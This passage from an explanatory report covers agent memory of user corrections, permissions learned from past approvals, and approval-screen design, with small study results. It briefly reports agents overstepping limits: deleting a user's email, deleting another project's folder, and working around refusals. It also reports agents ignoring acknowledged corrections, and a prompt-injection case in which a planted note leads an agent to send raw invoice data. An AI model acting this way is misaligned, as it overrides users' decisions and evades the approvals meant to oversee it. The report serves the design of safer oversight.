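| Checked rule | The software turns it into a requirement and tests the agent's work against it | The software may misread what the person meant |
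| Retraining | A developer uses it, with many others, to change the model itself | It is slow and costly, and hard to confine to one owner |

Stored memory is common in coding agents. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds for its coding agent, instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes from their corrections. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes at the start of a session, so a rule further down may not reach the model. Anthropic says that the model receives both kinds as context and that the software doesn't enforce them. The "hard rule" that Summer Yue's agent saved after deleting her email was a note of this sort. Anthropic recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is code that runs before a tool call and can refuse it.

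Retraining has a longer history. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published DAgger, a method for training a program to imitate an expert. A program that only copies demonstrations soon makes a small mistake and ends up in a situation the expert never demonstrated. In DAgger, the program therefore acts first, and the expert then says what the program should have done in the situations it reached. These answers are added to the training data, and the program is trained again.

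Vahdat and Vaezipoor describe a later method, from Gao and colleagues in 2024, that infers a user's preferences from their edits to a draft. It gives those preferences to the model for similar writing tasks, so the model doesn't have to change.

For one owner's corrections, that is usually the better approach. The chair seller's model probably serves thousands of other businesses, and some of them don't need expiry dates on quotes. Training can also make a model worse at things it did well before.

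### Having a rule and following it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how much it helps to give an agent past corrections. They started with 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. These contained 142 cases in which an agent had violated one of the person's corrections. The researchers turned 19 cases into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. They took the correction out of each task and built the agents' memories and rules from the other 123 cases. Six models then did the tasks under five conditions:

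| What the agent received | Checks passed | Out of 29, about |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% | 9 |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory program for agents | 42.5% | 12 |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% | 16 |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% | 16 |
| The relevant rules, compiled with conditions and checks | 70.1% | 20 |

Picking out the relevant rules made no real difference, at least with only 29 rules. Compiling the rules helped much more, but it changed both how the software expressed them and whether it checked the result, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

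The agents that failed often acknowledged the correction, or even repeated it in their plan, but did not act on it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

The exact percentages depend on one person's habits. The researchers also chose corrections that the person had needed to repeat, so these may be unusually hard for agents to follow. The gap between plain and compiled rules is fewer than five checks per model.

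### One correction, step by step

Suppose the seller reads a price quote and writes: "You left out how long the price holds. Never quote a price without the expiry date." Zhou, Guo and colleagues built the TellOnce system for coding agents, but its steps would also work for this correction.

1. **Detect the correction.** A language model reads the message by itself and decides whether it might contain a lesson, leaning towards yes when it is unsure. "Send me the timber invoice" would stop here.

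2. **Interpret it.** The software reads the recent conversation to find out which quote the seller means. It identifies what the seller rejects (a price with no date) and what was acceptable (the rest of the email), and has to support this with exact quotations from the seller's message.

3. **Decide whether it should persist.** "Never" indicates a lasting rule, whereas "put an expiry date on this one" would apply to a single email. If the seller wrote only "add a date when it matters", the software couldn't tell when that is, so it wouldn't activate a rule. In a test with 192 instructions, TellOnce rejected all 48 temporary ones and deferred all 24 with an unclear trigger. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting ones. Missing a few is the safer kind of error, since the seller can repeat a correction but may not notice a rule that should never have existed.

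4. **Set the scope and exceptions.** The rule applies to emails that offer a customer a price. It doesn't apply to an order the company places with a supplier, or to an email that mentions what chairs cost last year. The seller hasn't said how long a price should hold, and the software mustn't fill that in. Otherwise the agent could satisfy the rule by inventing a date, and the customer might hold the company to it. In the same test, two judges agreed that the software had captured the full meaning of only 105 of the 120 lasting instructions, so it would be sensible to show the seller each new rule before using it.

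5. **Reconcile it with older rules.** The seller's agent already has a rule about delivery charges, which is a separate requirement, so the software keeps both. If the seller later adds that customers with fixed-price contracts don't need a date, that becomes an exception to the expiry rule. TellOnce removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. On 16 real corrections, it chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, and in 13 it also applied the update to the right rule.

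6. **Build a check and test it.** TellOnce uses ordinary code only for simple requirements that apply everywhere, such as a word limit. The expiry rule depends on whether an email offers a price, so a language model has to judge it. The software writes between three and nine test examples, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if those labels and the check's own results all match the expected answers. If it still fails after three rounds of revision, the agent keeps the rule as guidance, without a check.

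7. **Apply it later.** At the start of each turn, the software selects the rules that fit the task and gives them to the agent. If the agent then proposes a quote without a date, the check refuses the tool call and returns the reason, and the agent can fix the email. TellOnce allows up to three such repairs for each message from the user. The agent can also appeal against a judgement once, with evidence.

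For the expiry rule, the check might give these results:

| Proposed email | Result |
|---|---|
| "40 chairs cost $7,200. This price is valid until 14 March." | Pass |
| "40 chairs cost $7,200. Prices may change." | Fail |
| "Your chairs will arrive on Tuesday." | Not applicable |
| "Please see the attached quote", when the checker can't read the attachment | Unknown |

TellOnce doesn't count "unknown" as a pass, but it only reminds the agent and doesn't block the action. That is reasonable for a file the agent can fix later, but the chair company should have a person open the attachment before the email goes out.

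For the same reason, the check has to run before the mail tool does. In the researchers' experiments, TellOnce could refuse a tool call before it ran. The plugins they released for three coding agents check only after a tool has run or when the agent finishes its reply, and by then the customer has the quote. The seller's developer should place the check before the approval request. The seller would then see only quotes that had passed, and could concentrate on the price, which the check doesn't verify.

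Step 7 also gets harder as rules accumulate. TellOnce selected 93.3% of the rules that applied to a task when it had 47 stored, but only 80.0% when it had 497. A larger share of the rules it selected were also irrelevant.

### Tests with simulated users

The 29 checks tested how agents use existing rules. To test learning as well, Zhou, Guo and colleagues had a language model play three users, each with a hidden list of preferences. The simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what the agents had learned and gave them new tasks without any corrections.

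They used two sets of tasks. In ClawArena, an agent works with files that change during the task, and in MemoryArena it plans group travel. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these are the shares of answers that violated at least one preference:

| Method | ClawArena | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| Mem0 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
| PGMem, the strongest competing method | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| TellOnce's relevant rules as text, without checks | 55.5% | 14.1% |
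| Full TellOnce | 39.2% | 12.6% |

On ClawArena, the rules by themselves cut violations by 26 percentage points compared with PGMem, and the checks cut them by another 16. On travel planning, TellOnce led PGMem by only three points, which is less than the variation between the three users. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. GPT-5.6 Luna had similar results on ClawArena, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated a preference in 68.8% of its answers there.

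Simulated users are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for real ones. In a comparison with 790 moments from five AI researchers' real sessions, the simulation objected at 95% of the moments when the person had objected and stayed silent at 94% of the moments when the person had not. But its complaint matched the person's only two thirds of the time.

Another weakness of the scoring is that one model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote and ran TellOnce's checks, and judged the final answers. If the model misinterprets a preference, it may make the same mistake in both the checks and the judging, which would make TellOnce look better than it is.

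Even with that possible advantage, TellOnce left violations in 39% of Sol's answers on ClawArena, so the chair seller would still have to check for the date.

### When several people correct the same agent

TellOnce's tests gave each agent one user. In a team, the software also has to store whose rule it is. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, Forge Decision Context, groups corrections by the person who gave them, and a later correction from the same person replaces an earlier one. If two people disagree, it keeps both versions and chooses between them when the agent needs a rule:

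1. If the person asking has their own version, the system uses that.
2. Otherwise, it uses the version that the most corrections support.
3. If there is no majority, it uses neither.

Suppose the seller wants expiry dates on quotes, but a sales assistant thinks they put customers off and has told the agent to omit them. The assistant's quotes would then go out without dates. If two more assistants agreed, the agent would also omit dates from the quotes of a new colleague who had never expressed a view. Following colleagues' preferences this way works for personal matters such as the layout of a table, but an expiry date limits how long the company is committed to a price. The owner should decide that, however many colleagues disagree, so the software has to store each person's authority as well as their name.

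The researchers tested the system on 71 scenarios. In each, they corrected an agent's work on one company and then asked the agent about another. The system followed the corrections 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a simple search through old conversations and 10% for an agent with no memory. With five other models, the system followed them 93% to 97% of the time. The same team built the system, the scenarios and the scoring, so the rate would probably be lower on other people's work.

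They found that searching by similarity tends to miss rules about format, because a question like "What would 40 chairs cost?" has little in common with a rule about date format. The system therefore supplies format rules at the start of every task, and other rules when the data they depend on appears.

The researchers also found that attaching a reason to each rule didn't improve compliance and sometimes lowered it slightly. They think a model given the reason may treat it as inapplicable. The reason is still worth storing where people can read it, because someone will eventually have to decide whether the rule still makes sense.

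### How memory does harm

A stored lesson can also make an agent fail at something it could already do. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures by agents with a memory, all on tasks that the same agent had solved in three out of three attempts without one. A model acting as judge traced 184 of them (52%) to a memory that the agent had followed:

| What went wrong | Failures |
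|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 |
| The memory was right, but for a different situation | 41 |
| The agent misused a correct memory | 45 |
| The agent overlooked a better memory | 28 |

Under one stored rule, a household task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The record of the run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule.

The researchers' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the record it came from, so that the agent can open the record when it has doubts. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 4.5% of the time with linked lessons and 6.5% with the same lessons unlinked. Memory didn't cause all of these failures, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when the researchers reran it without memory. Overall, the lessons did more good than harm. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with unlinked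 lessons and 90.2 with linked ones.

A wrong lesson can also come back after somebody deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Suppose the seller's agent loses one large sale and wrongly concludes that quotes above $5,000 need a 10% discount. It stores this as a rule and starts offering the discount, and some of those customers buy. Somebody then deletes the rule, but the emails the agent wrote because of it stay in the records. When the software next looks there for lessons, it finds discounted quotes that led to sales and derives the same rule again.

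The evidence for this loop is suggestive. The researchers flagged stored rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records made under a flagged rule. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since they might lead to both bad rules and failures.

The evidence against keeping rules is stronger. Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored their self-written guidance with agents that discarded it after each task and kept only the records. The agents that discarded it did better in all four comparisons. The smallest improvement was from 92.7% to 96.0% of tasks, and the largest was from 26.7% to 54.7%.

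Wrong guidance did surprisingly little damage in another of their tests, which gave a model deliberately correct or incorrect instructions for 30 tasks. The model completed 23% of the tasks without instructions, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones, about one task fewer than with none.

All these lessons were the agents' own guesses about why they had succeeded or failed. A correction is better evidence of what an owner wants, so the software should not discard the seller's rule after every email. But its wording of that rule is still an interpretation, so it should keep the seller's original message with the rule and base any later revision on that message, not on quotes the agent wrote while following the rule.

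Even a correct rule does harm when the agent applies it to the wrong people or in the wrong part of the user's life. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that applies a user's preference for quick decisions to a decision the user shares with others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested agents on simulated users based on television characters, who often wanted different treatment at work and at home. Storing preferences in files helped the agents choose correctly, but the agents also carried preferences from one setting into the other. The chair seller's agent could make the same mistake if it also handles private email, by putting an expiry date on an offer to sell a neighbour an old bicycle.

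### When a rule goes out of date

The seller may cancel the expiry rule, but often nobody does. Suppose the company moves to an online shop where prices change daily and quotes last a day at most. The seller doesn't mention the rule, so the agent keeps promising customers that quotes last two weeks. TellOnce would keep the rule because nobody had explicitly withdrawn it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning a commute. The model shouldn't suggest cycling, even though the message about the leg didn't mention it. The test had 400 scenarios with three questions each, and the best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models released since the paper came out in May 2026 may do better, but an owner shouldn't count on an agent to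 retire its own rules.

Software can recheck some memories automatically. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores each fact about a project with pointers to the lines of code that support it, and checks those lines again before using the fact. GitHub's engineers said in January 2026 that this takes only a few quick lookups. A personal preference has no supporting code, so Copilot judges for itself whether the preference still applies. The seller's developer could link the expiry rule to the page of the company's terms that sets the two-week period, and ask the seller to review the rule whenever that page changes.

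Copilot also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. That clears out clutter, but it would be a poor policy for the chair company, where a rule about Christmas delivery dates would be deleted long before the next Christmas. It would be better to give each rule a review date and ask the owner on that date whether to keep it.

Once the seller withdraws a rule, the software should keep it in memory and mark it as retracted. *HabitusMem* (2026) does this with preferences, so that the agent can recognise a retracted one even when it is worded differently and avoid acting on it. The record could also stop the software from relearning the old rule if it looks for patterns in the company's sent folder, which is full of quotes with two-week expiry dates.

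### Who may change a rule

A rule affects every later email it covers, so the software should restrict who may create one as strictly as it restricts who may approve an action. A customer who writes "always give us 60 days" is making a request for the seller to consider, not correcting the agent.

Copilot creates shared facts about a project only from the work of people allowed to change its code, and the project's owners can delete those facts. A user's personal preferences apply only to that user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a looser arrangement in which an agent could also see other users' preferences. The agent was instructed to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative, to use other users' preferences only as weak hints, and never to copy their exact values.

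Anthropic lets an organisation install an instruction file that individual users can't exclude. It warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily, so it advises people to review their files regularly and remove outdated or conflicting instructions.

An agent can't resolve some conflicts from the stored records. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 such conflicts, including cases where people adopt a habit, give it up and try it again. If the seller has alternated between two-week and four-week quotes all year, the agent should ask which one applies now.

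Turning off an agent's memory doesn't necessarily delete what it has stored. Since May 2026, a project's administrators have been able to turn off Copilot's memory for that project, but GitHub notes that the existing facts stay in storage. An owner who wants to remove a bad rule has to delete or retract it separately.

### Why a current instruction normally comes first

Suppose the seller writes, "Leave the date off this one, we've agreed the price for the whole year." The agent should leave it off, even though the stored rule begins with "never". The seller knows something about this customer that the rule doesn't cover, and the rule is only the software's interpretation of an older message. TellOnce directs the agent to follow current instructions over learned rules. It also leaves the stored rule unchanged when the seller says "this time" and revises it when the seller says "from now on".

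This priority should depend on the person's authority. A sales assistant who tells the agent to omit the date is also giving a current instruction, but the agent should ask the seller if the seller made the rule for the whole company.

Neither a current instruction nor a learned rule replaces the recorded approval the mail tool requires. Suppose the seller writes, "You didn't need to ask me about that." A rule based on this comment would amount to a standing permission, even though the comment may sound like feedback on the agent's manners. The seller should grant that kind of permission in the permission settings instead.

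## Learning when to ask from past approvals and refusals

Few owners write down when an agent should ask them first, but every approval request they answer leaves a record. If the chair seller has approved 40 payments to the same timber supplier, software could predict the next answer and stop asking. The seller would get fewer requests without having to state a rule or correct the agent. But the software would also copy the seller's careless approvals, and the record alone doesn't show which approvals were careless.

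### Predicting the next answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built such a predictor for requests to share personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could pass to a tool, such as whether it could give a tax program a social security number. The choices were to share always, share this once, refuse this once or refuse always. In five questions, the assistant asked to share data that the task didn't need.

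The predictor gives a language model the person's age range, education, gender, attitudes to privacy and experience with AI, along with their earlier decisions about sharing data. Each decision is listed with the task, the kind of data and the tool that requested it. A second program finds people who made similar decisions and uses their choices to predict what this person would do. The language model receives that program's most confident predictions as further examples. It then predicts whether the person would share the data or refuse, and scores its confidence.

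| Personal history available | Requests it answered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1–4 earlier tasks | All | 77.7% |
| Decisions from 4–16 earlier tasks | All | 85.1% |
| The same, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The test used only "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of those 7,563 answers gave permission to share. A program that always predicted "share" would therefore be right 69.3% of the time, more often than the predictor without a personal history, but it would share everything people wanted to withhold. The predictor without a history wrongly allowed 30.6% of the requests that people refused, and the full version wrongly allowed 15.2%.

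At those rates, the full predictor would wrongly allow about 47 requests in every 1,000 and wrongly refuse about 103. A person can reverse a wrong refusal by sharing the data later, but can't take back a passport number once it has been shared. Acting only on confident predictions would cut the mistakes to about 15, though the person would still have to answer 741 of the 1,000 requests.

The predictor was right for every request to share hobbies but for only 59.1% of requests for payment details. For one participant it was right just 49% of the time, probably because this person shared freely for travel and health but tended to refuse for shopping and finance. The study didn't cover approvals of payments, deletions or messages, so its accuracy figures don't apply to them.

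### Why a predicted click may not be an acceptable action

People often share more data than a task needs. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, so a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would have shared the unnecessary data too. No participant made the appropriate decision on every request.

In Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands, a program that always predicted "approve" would have matched the testers' answers 86% of the time while letting every dangerous command through.

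Some approvals only express a preference, such as whether someone is happy to share their taste in music. Nobody else can say that they are wrong, so a predictor only needs to learn what they would choose. Whether a payment is going to the right bank account is a question of fact. If the timber supplier's 41st invoice gives a new account number, forty approved payments to the old account are no evidence that the new one is correct.

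### What drives people's decisions

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more widely recruited ones. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, these shares said that a given circumstance affected their decisions:

| Circumstance | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | More willing to approve | 82.2% |
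| The access has clear limits | More willing to approve | 81.3% |
| The action writes, deletes or needs extra privileges | Check more carefully | 76.6% |
| The action doesn't fit the task | Less willing to approve | 67.3% |
| The request is unexpected | Check more carefully | 63.6% |
| Experience or reputation makes them trust the tool or its maker | More willing to approve | 57.0% |

Software that learns from past approvals and refusals has to store the circumstances with each decision. If the seller approves 30 deletions in a practice copy of the stock database, software that records only "deletion, approved" could then make deletions in the live database without asking.

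People sometimes approve requests for reasons unrelated to the action. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would read nothing and only test the result. Another noticed that the requests all looked alike and "stopped caring". Software that learned from either person's approvals would count them as signs of trust, even though they resulted from a deadline or boredom.

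### Hedwig, an agent that adjusts how often it asks

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with a developer from that developer's past decisions. The agent records approvals, refusals, corrections and how carefully the developer reviews changes. It stores corrections as text and gives the relevant ones to the language model. Separately, a small statistical program estimates whether each proposed action can go ahead, based on 13 facts about the action, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions.

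Approvals never override the developer's firm limits, such as a ban on changing the live settings. Where no firm limit applies, the score determines how the agent handles an action. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary for later inspection, and only those below 0.20 waited for the developer. Three refusals on one file make the agent more cautious with that file, while five approvals on another make it less cautious there. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area without erasing the rest of what the agent has learned.

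The wide middle band makes sense for code that a developer can easily restore. It wouldn't suit the chair seller's emails, because an email with a score of 0.25 would go out before the seller saw it.

In a test with invented developers, each version of the agent made 11 changes to a small program. A language model judged that a cautious developer would want to review four of them. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Anthropic's Claude Code, with the cautious developer's wishes in its instruction file, asked about two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still asked four times, while Claude Code didn't ask at all. The test illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show which agent is better, because each version ran only once and Hedwig started with 60 training decisions. Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested Hedwig with real developers.

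By the paper's own definition, the program gave a risky type of change less weight against automatic approval after learning from the cautious developer's decisions, and more weight after learning from the permissive developer's. This is the reverse of what users would want. It may be a labelling mistake or an accident of the 15 invented decisions behind each result, but it is a good reason to test a learned policy on sample actions before relying on it.

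Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90% of requests, but it keeps its checks on security-sensitive changes. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of requests, so the typical user would meet this threshold whether or not they read the requests.

### Refusing an action or the approach behind it

A refusal takes more effort than an approval, so it is usually better evidence of what someone wants, but it can still be ambiguous. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limit they had meant to set.

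The researchers contrast "you may not read my passwords file" with "don't attempt anything that needs my password". An agent told the first can reasonably look for a solution that doesn't involve the file. But if the person meant the second, an agent that keeps trying ignores a decision the person thought they had made.

Suppose the chair seller refuses an email offering a customer a 10% discount. Software that records only "email, refused" may start asking about every email, yet let the agent put the same discount on the customer's invoice. The approval screen could let the seller choose between "not this wording", "no discount for this customer" and "stop this task". Choosing would take the seller one more second, and the software could then learn what the seller was refusing.

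The agent also needs to know what the refusal meant. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide to the software around a model, warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It suggests that the message say whether a person, a rule or a safety check refused, or whether nobody was there to answer. The message should also state that the action did not happen and, for a firm rule, forbid workarounds. An agent that learns from past refusals needs the same information, because a request that timed out while the seller was at lunch is not evidence that the seller objects to it.

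### How broad standing permissions become

Instead of predicting each answer, software can offer the owner a standing permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes three widths, which at the chair company might look like this:

| Width | Example | What the agent can then do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| One exact action | Send this reminder to this customer | Repeat the same email, with no changes |
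| A group with a visible limit | Send payment reminders to existing customers | Write any reminder to any existing customer |
| A whole tool | Use the mail tool | Send anything to anyone |

In practice, people choose very broad permissions. Among command-line users of Anthropic's coding agent who had written a rule allowing some commands, almost all had allowed either any command or a programming language that can do practically anything. According to Anthropic, the share of users who had written a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week in June 2026. Anthropic's automated reviewer now suspends the broadest rules while it is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

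Many people may choose "Always Allow" just to make the prompt go away. In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 13 of the 16 study participants did this, and only three read prompts carefully. The paper's program, ConLeash, offers narrower choices. If an agent tries to search a sales folder, the user can allow searches in that folder, and the program asks again if the agent later tries to search the whole home directory.

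With ConLeash, participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only standing permission available covered the whole tool. Permissions they had already granted in ConLeash covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls, so even narrow permissions saved a lot of work. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which agents had gone beyond an earlier permission's natural limits 291 times. ConLeash flagged 278 of these cases. Permission for a whole tool flagged none, because the user is never asked again. Anthropic's automated reviewer flagged six, because it looks for dangerous actions and most of these were ordinary actions in a new place. The researchers defined the limits in the same terms that ConLeash uses, which favours their program, and going beyond a limit isn't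 necessarily harmful. In one session, though, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another.

### What 100 approvals prove

Suppose the chair seller has approved 100 supplier payments without a refusal and is considering a standing permission. Let *r* be the share of such payments that the seller would refuse in the long run. The chance of 100 approvals in a row is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

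*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

With 95% confidence, the refusal rate is at most about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of approvals gives approximately this upper limit.

That limits refusals, not harm. If a share *h* of the payments is harmful and the seller catches a share *d* of those, the seller refuses at least *h* × *d* of all payments. So *h* × *d* can be at most 0.03, and *h* can be at most 0.03 ÷ *d*. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the limit is

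0.03 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

If 22 of every 100 payments were harmful, the seller would catch three on average, but would catch none about one time in 20.

| Catch rate | Highest harmful share consistent with 100 straight approvals | Straight approvals needed to bring the limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | About 300 |
| 60%, roughly the best group in Yan's study | 5% | About 500 |
| 13.6%, Anthropic's testers overall | 22% | About 2,200 |
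| 5%, the same testers after 50 or more prompts | 59% | About 6,000 |

The 22% is the highest rate of harmful payments that the approvals alone can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. The seller would have the same record if every payment were fine, and most agents surely have a much lower rate.

The calculation assumes that the payments are independent and that future ones will come from the same mix. If the agent gets a new model or starts handling larger invoices, the old record may be of little use. The calculation also assumes that the catch rate is known and constant, but the seller's rate may differ from the testers' and would probably fall during a long run of requests.

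The seller must also have chosen these 100 payments in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after each refusal will eventually reach 100, however unreliable the agent is. At a true refusal rate of 5%, this would take about 3,360 requests on average, or 112 days at 30 requests a day.

Checking what happened after each payment gives much better evidence than counting approval clicks. Suppose the seller compares the 100 payments with the invoices and bank statements, thoroughly enough to catch nearly every bad payment. If the seller finds none, the 3% limit applies to the rate of bad payments.

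### Learning caution quickly and permission slowly

Refusals and approvals shouldn't count equally. Suppose the software is unsure whether a new kind of payment is harmful, and the seller refuses 13.6% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones (the 1% is invented). One refusal then multiplies the odds of harm by 13.6. One approval multiplies them by 86.4 ÷ 99, or 0.87, so it takes about 19 approvals to cancel out one refusal. If the seller refused 60% of harmful requests, five approvals would be enough. An agent can therefore get permission after fewer approvals if the approver is attentive. If the approver is tired and clicks by reflex, even 19 approvals are too few, because together they are closer to one decision than to 19 separate ones.

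Costs are also a reason to err on the side of asking. In the earlier payment example, asking cost $2 and a harmful payment lost $20,000, so if the software wrongly let one harmful payment through, that cost as much as 10,000 needless requests.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* sets a fixed limit on an agent's authority and applies a similar rule below that limit. The agent's current authority can be reduced at any time but expanded only on specified evidence, such as a record of passed tests. The chair seller might let the software learn to make supplier payments of up to $500 without asking, but require approval for any larger payment, however well the software has performed.

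An agent that learns slowly sends more requests. If it has 12 kinds of routine action and needs 50 approvals for each, the seller has to answer 600 requests, which cost $1,200 at $2 each. Shukla and colleagues count an unnecessary check-in as two seconds of a developer's time, but that leaves out approval fatigue. Slow learning is therefore worth the extra requests for payments and customer emails, but not for saving drafts. The software should also ask why the seller refused, so that a refusal over a typo doesn't lead to another 50 requests about payments.

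### Why standing permissions should expire

A standing permission can easily outlast the reason for it. The seller might click "always" during the December rush and forget by June. The work can also change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes a coding task that moves from editing and testing to releasing the software, where the same agent's actions have much larger consequences. A permission should therefore end when the task ends, when the agent changes significantly, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

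Owners also need a way to withdraw permissions early. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents let users change permissions over time, an option largely missing from the research proposals. Some newer designs also lack time limits. ConLeash, for example, can't yet express "allow this for today".

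GitHub's practice of deleting memories that go unused for 28 days would work better for permissions than for learned rules. If an unused permission lapses, the seller has to answer one more request. A "never" rule should stay until the seller withdraws it, because if it lapsed, the agent would gain freedom that nobody had decided to give it.

Renewals add few requests. Twenty permissions that each last three months need 80 renewals a year, fewer than the seller's agent sends in three days at 30 requests a day. To make the seller less likely to renew them all without thinking, the renewal screen should show how the agent has used each permission: how many payments it made, the largest one, and any supplier it paid for the first time. If the seller doesn't answer, the permission ends and the agent goes back to asking.

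## Making human review more reliable

Even an agent that learns well will sometimes have to ask a person for approval, and judging by the catch rates measured so far, that person will probably miss many harmful requests. An owner can try to catch more of them by sending the approver fewer requests, giving the approver better support, or having a program do most of the reviewing.

### Fewer requests

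The rule for when asking pays treats the catch rate as fixed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models an approver who tires instead. *Load* is the number of requests the approver has handled, *C* is the number they can handle before their attention slips, and *r* is their reliability, the chance that they catch a dangerous action:

***r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))**

Reliability stays at 100% up to the capacity *C*. Each request after that lowers it by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For an approver with a capacity of 25:

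| Load | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 50% |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 20% |

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan had labelled as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A program scored the risk of each action, and the simulation sent the riskier ones to the approver and let the rest run. When it sent all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions (about 47) got through. When it sent only the riskiest 80 (64%), 42% of the dangerous actions (about 35) got through, including those that ran without review. An approver with a capacity of 50 did best when sent 72% of the actions. In that case, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the approver was sent all of them.

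In this model, a request can only affect the requests after it. The extra 45 requests did harm because some came before dangerous actions in the queue. So if the chair seller reviews a batch of requests together, the software should put the riskiest first. It can't do this when the agent needs each answer before continuing.

Turan's simulation involved no real people. He assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that more requests can make a system less safe follows from that assumption. The detection rates are also unrealistic, since a fresh approver in the model catches everything, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The formula also has no term for rest, so taking a break doesn't reduce an approver's fatigue. Evidence from real reviewers does point in the same direction. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 400 people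 who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved 14.5 percentage points more of it as they gained experience.

When Turan assumed no fatigue, the result was nearly the opposite. If letting through the worst actions was counted as 50 times as bad as a needless request, the best policy was to send almost everything to the approver. The case for sending fewer requests therefore depends on how quickly approvers tire. Anthropic's two rates, from early in a session and after 50 prompts, are too few to show how fatigue develops over a session.

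Asking people to approve fewer actions didn't improve their decisions in Yan's study, but the session was too short to tire them much. With the screening model, the assistant completed slightly more of the actions the day's tasks required (96.9%, compared with 94.1% when people decided on every action), perhaps because people had fewer chances to refuse one by mistake.

### Showing the approver what an action would do

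Some harmful requests look harmless even to an approver who reads every word. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A misleading note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with data the user had told it not to send.

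The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| Contents of the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
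| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the fourth screen highlighted the relevant log entries and had a sentence just above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, and the effect could plausibly range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Organising the facts made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fuller screens.

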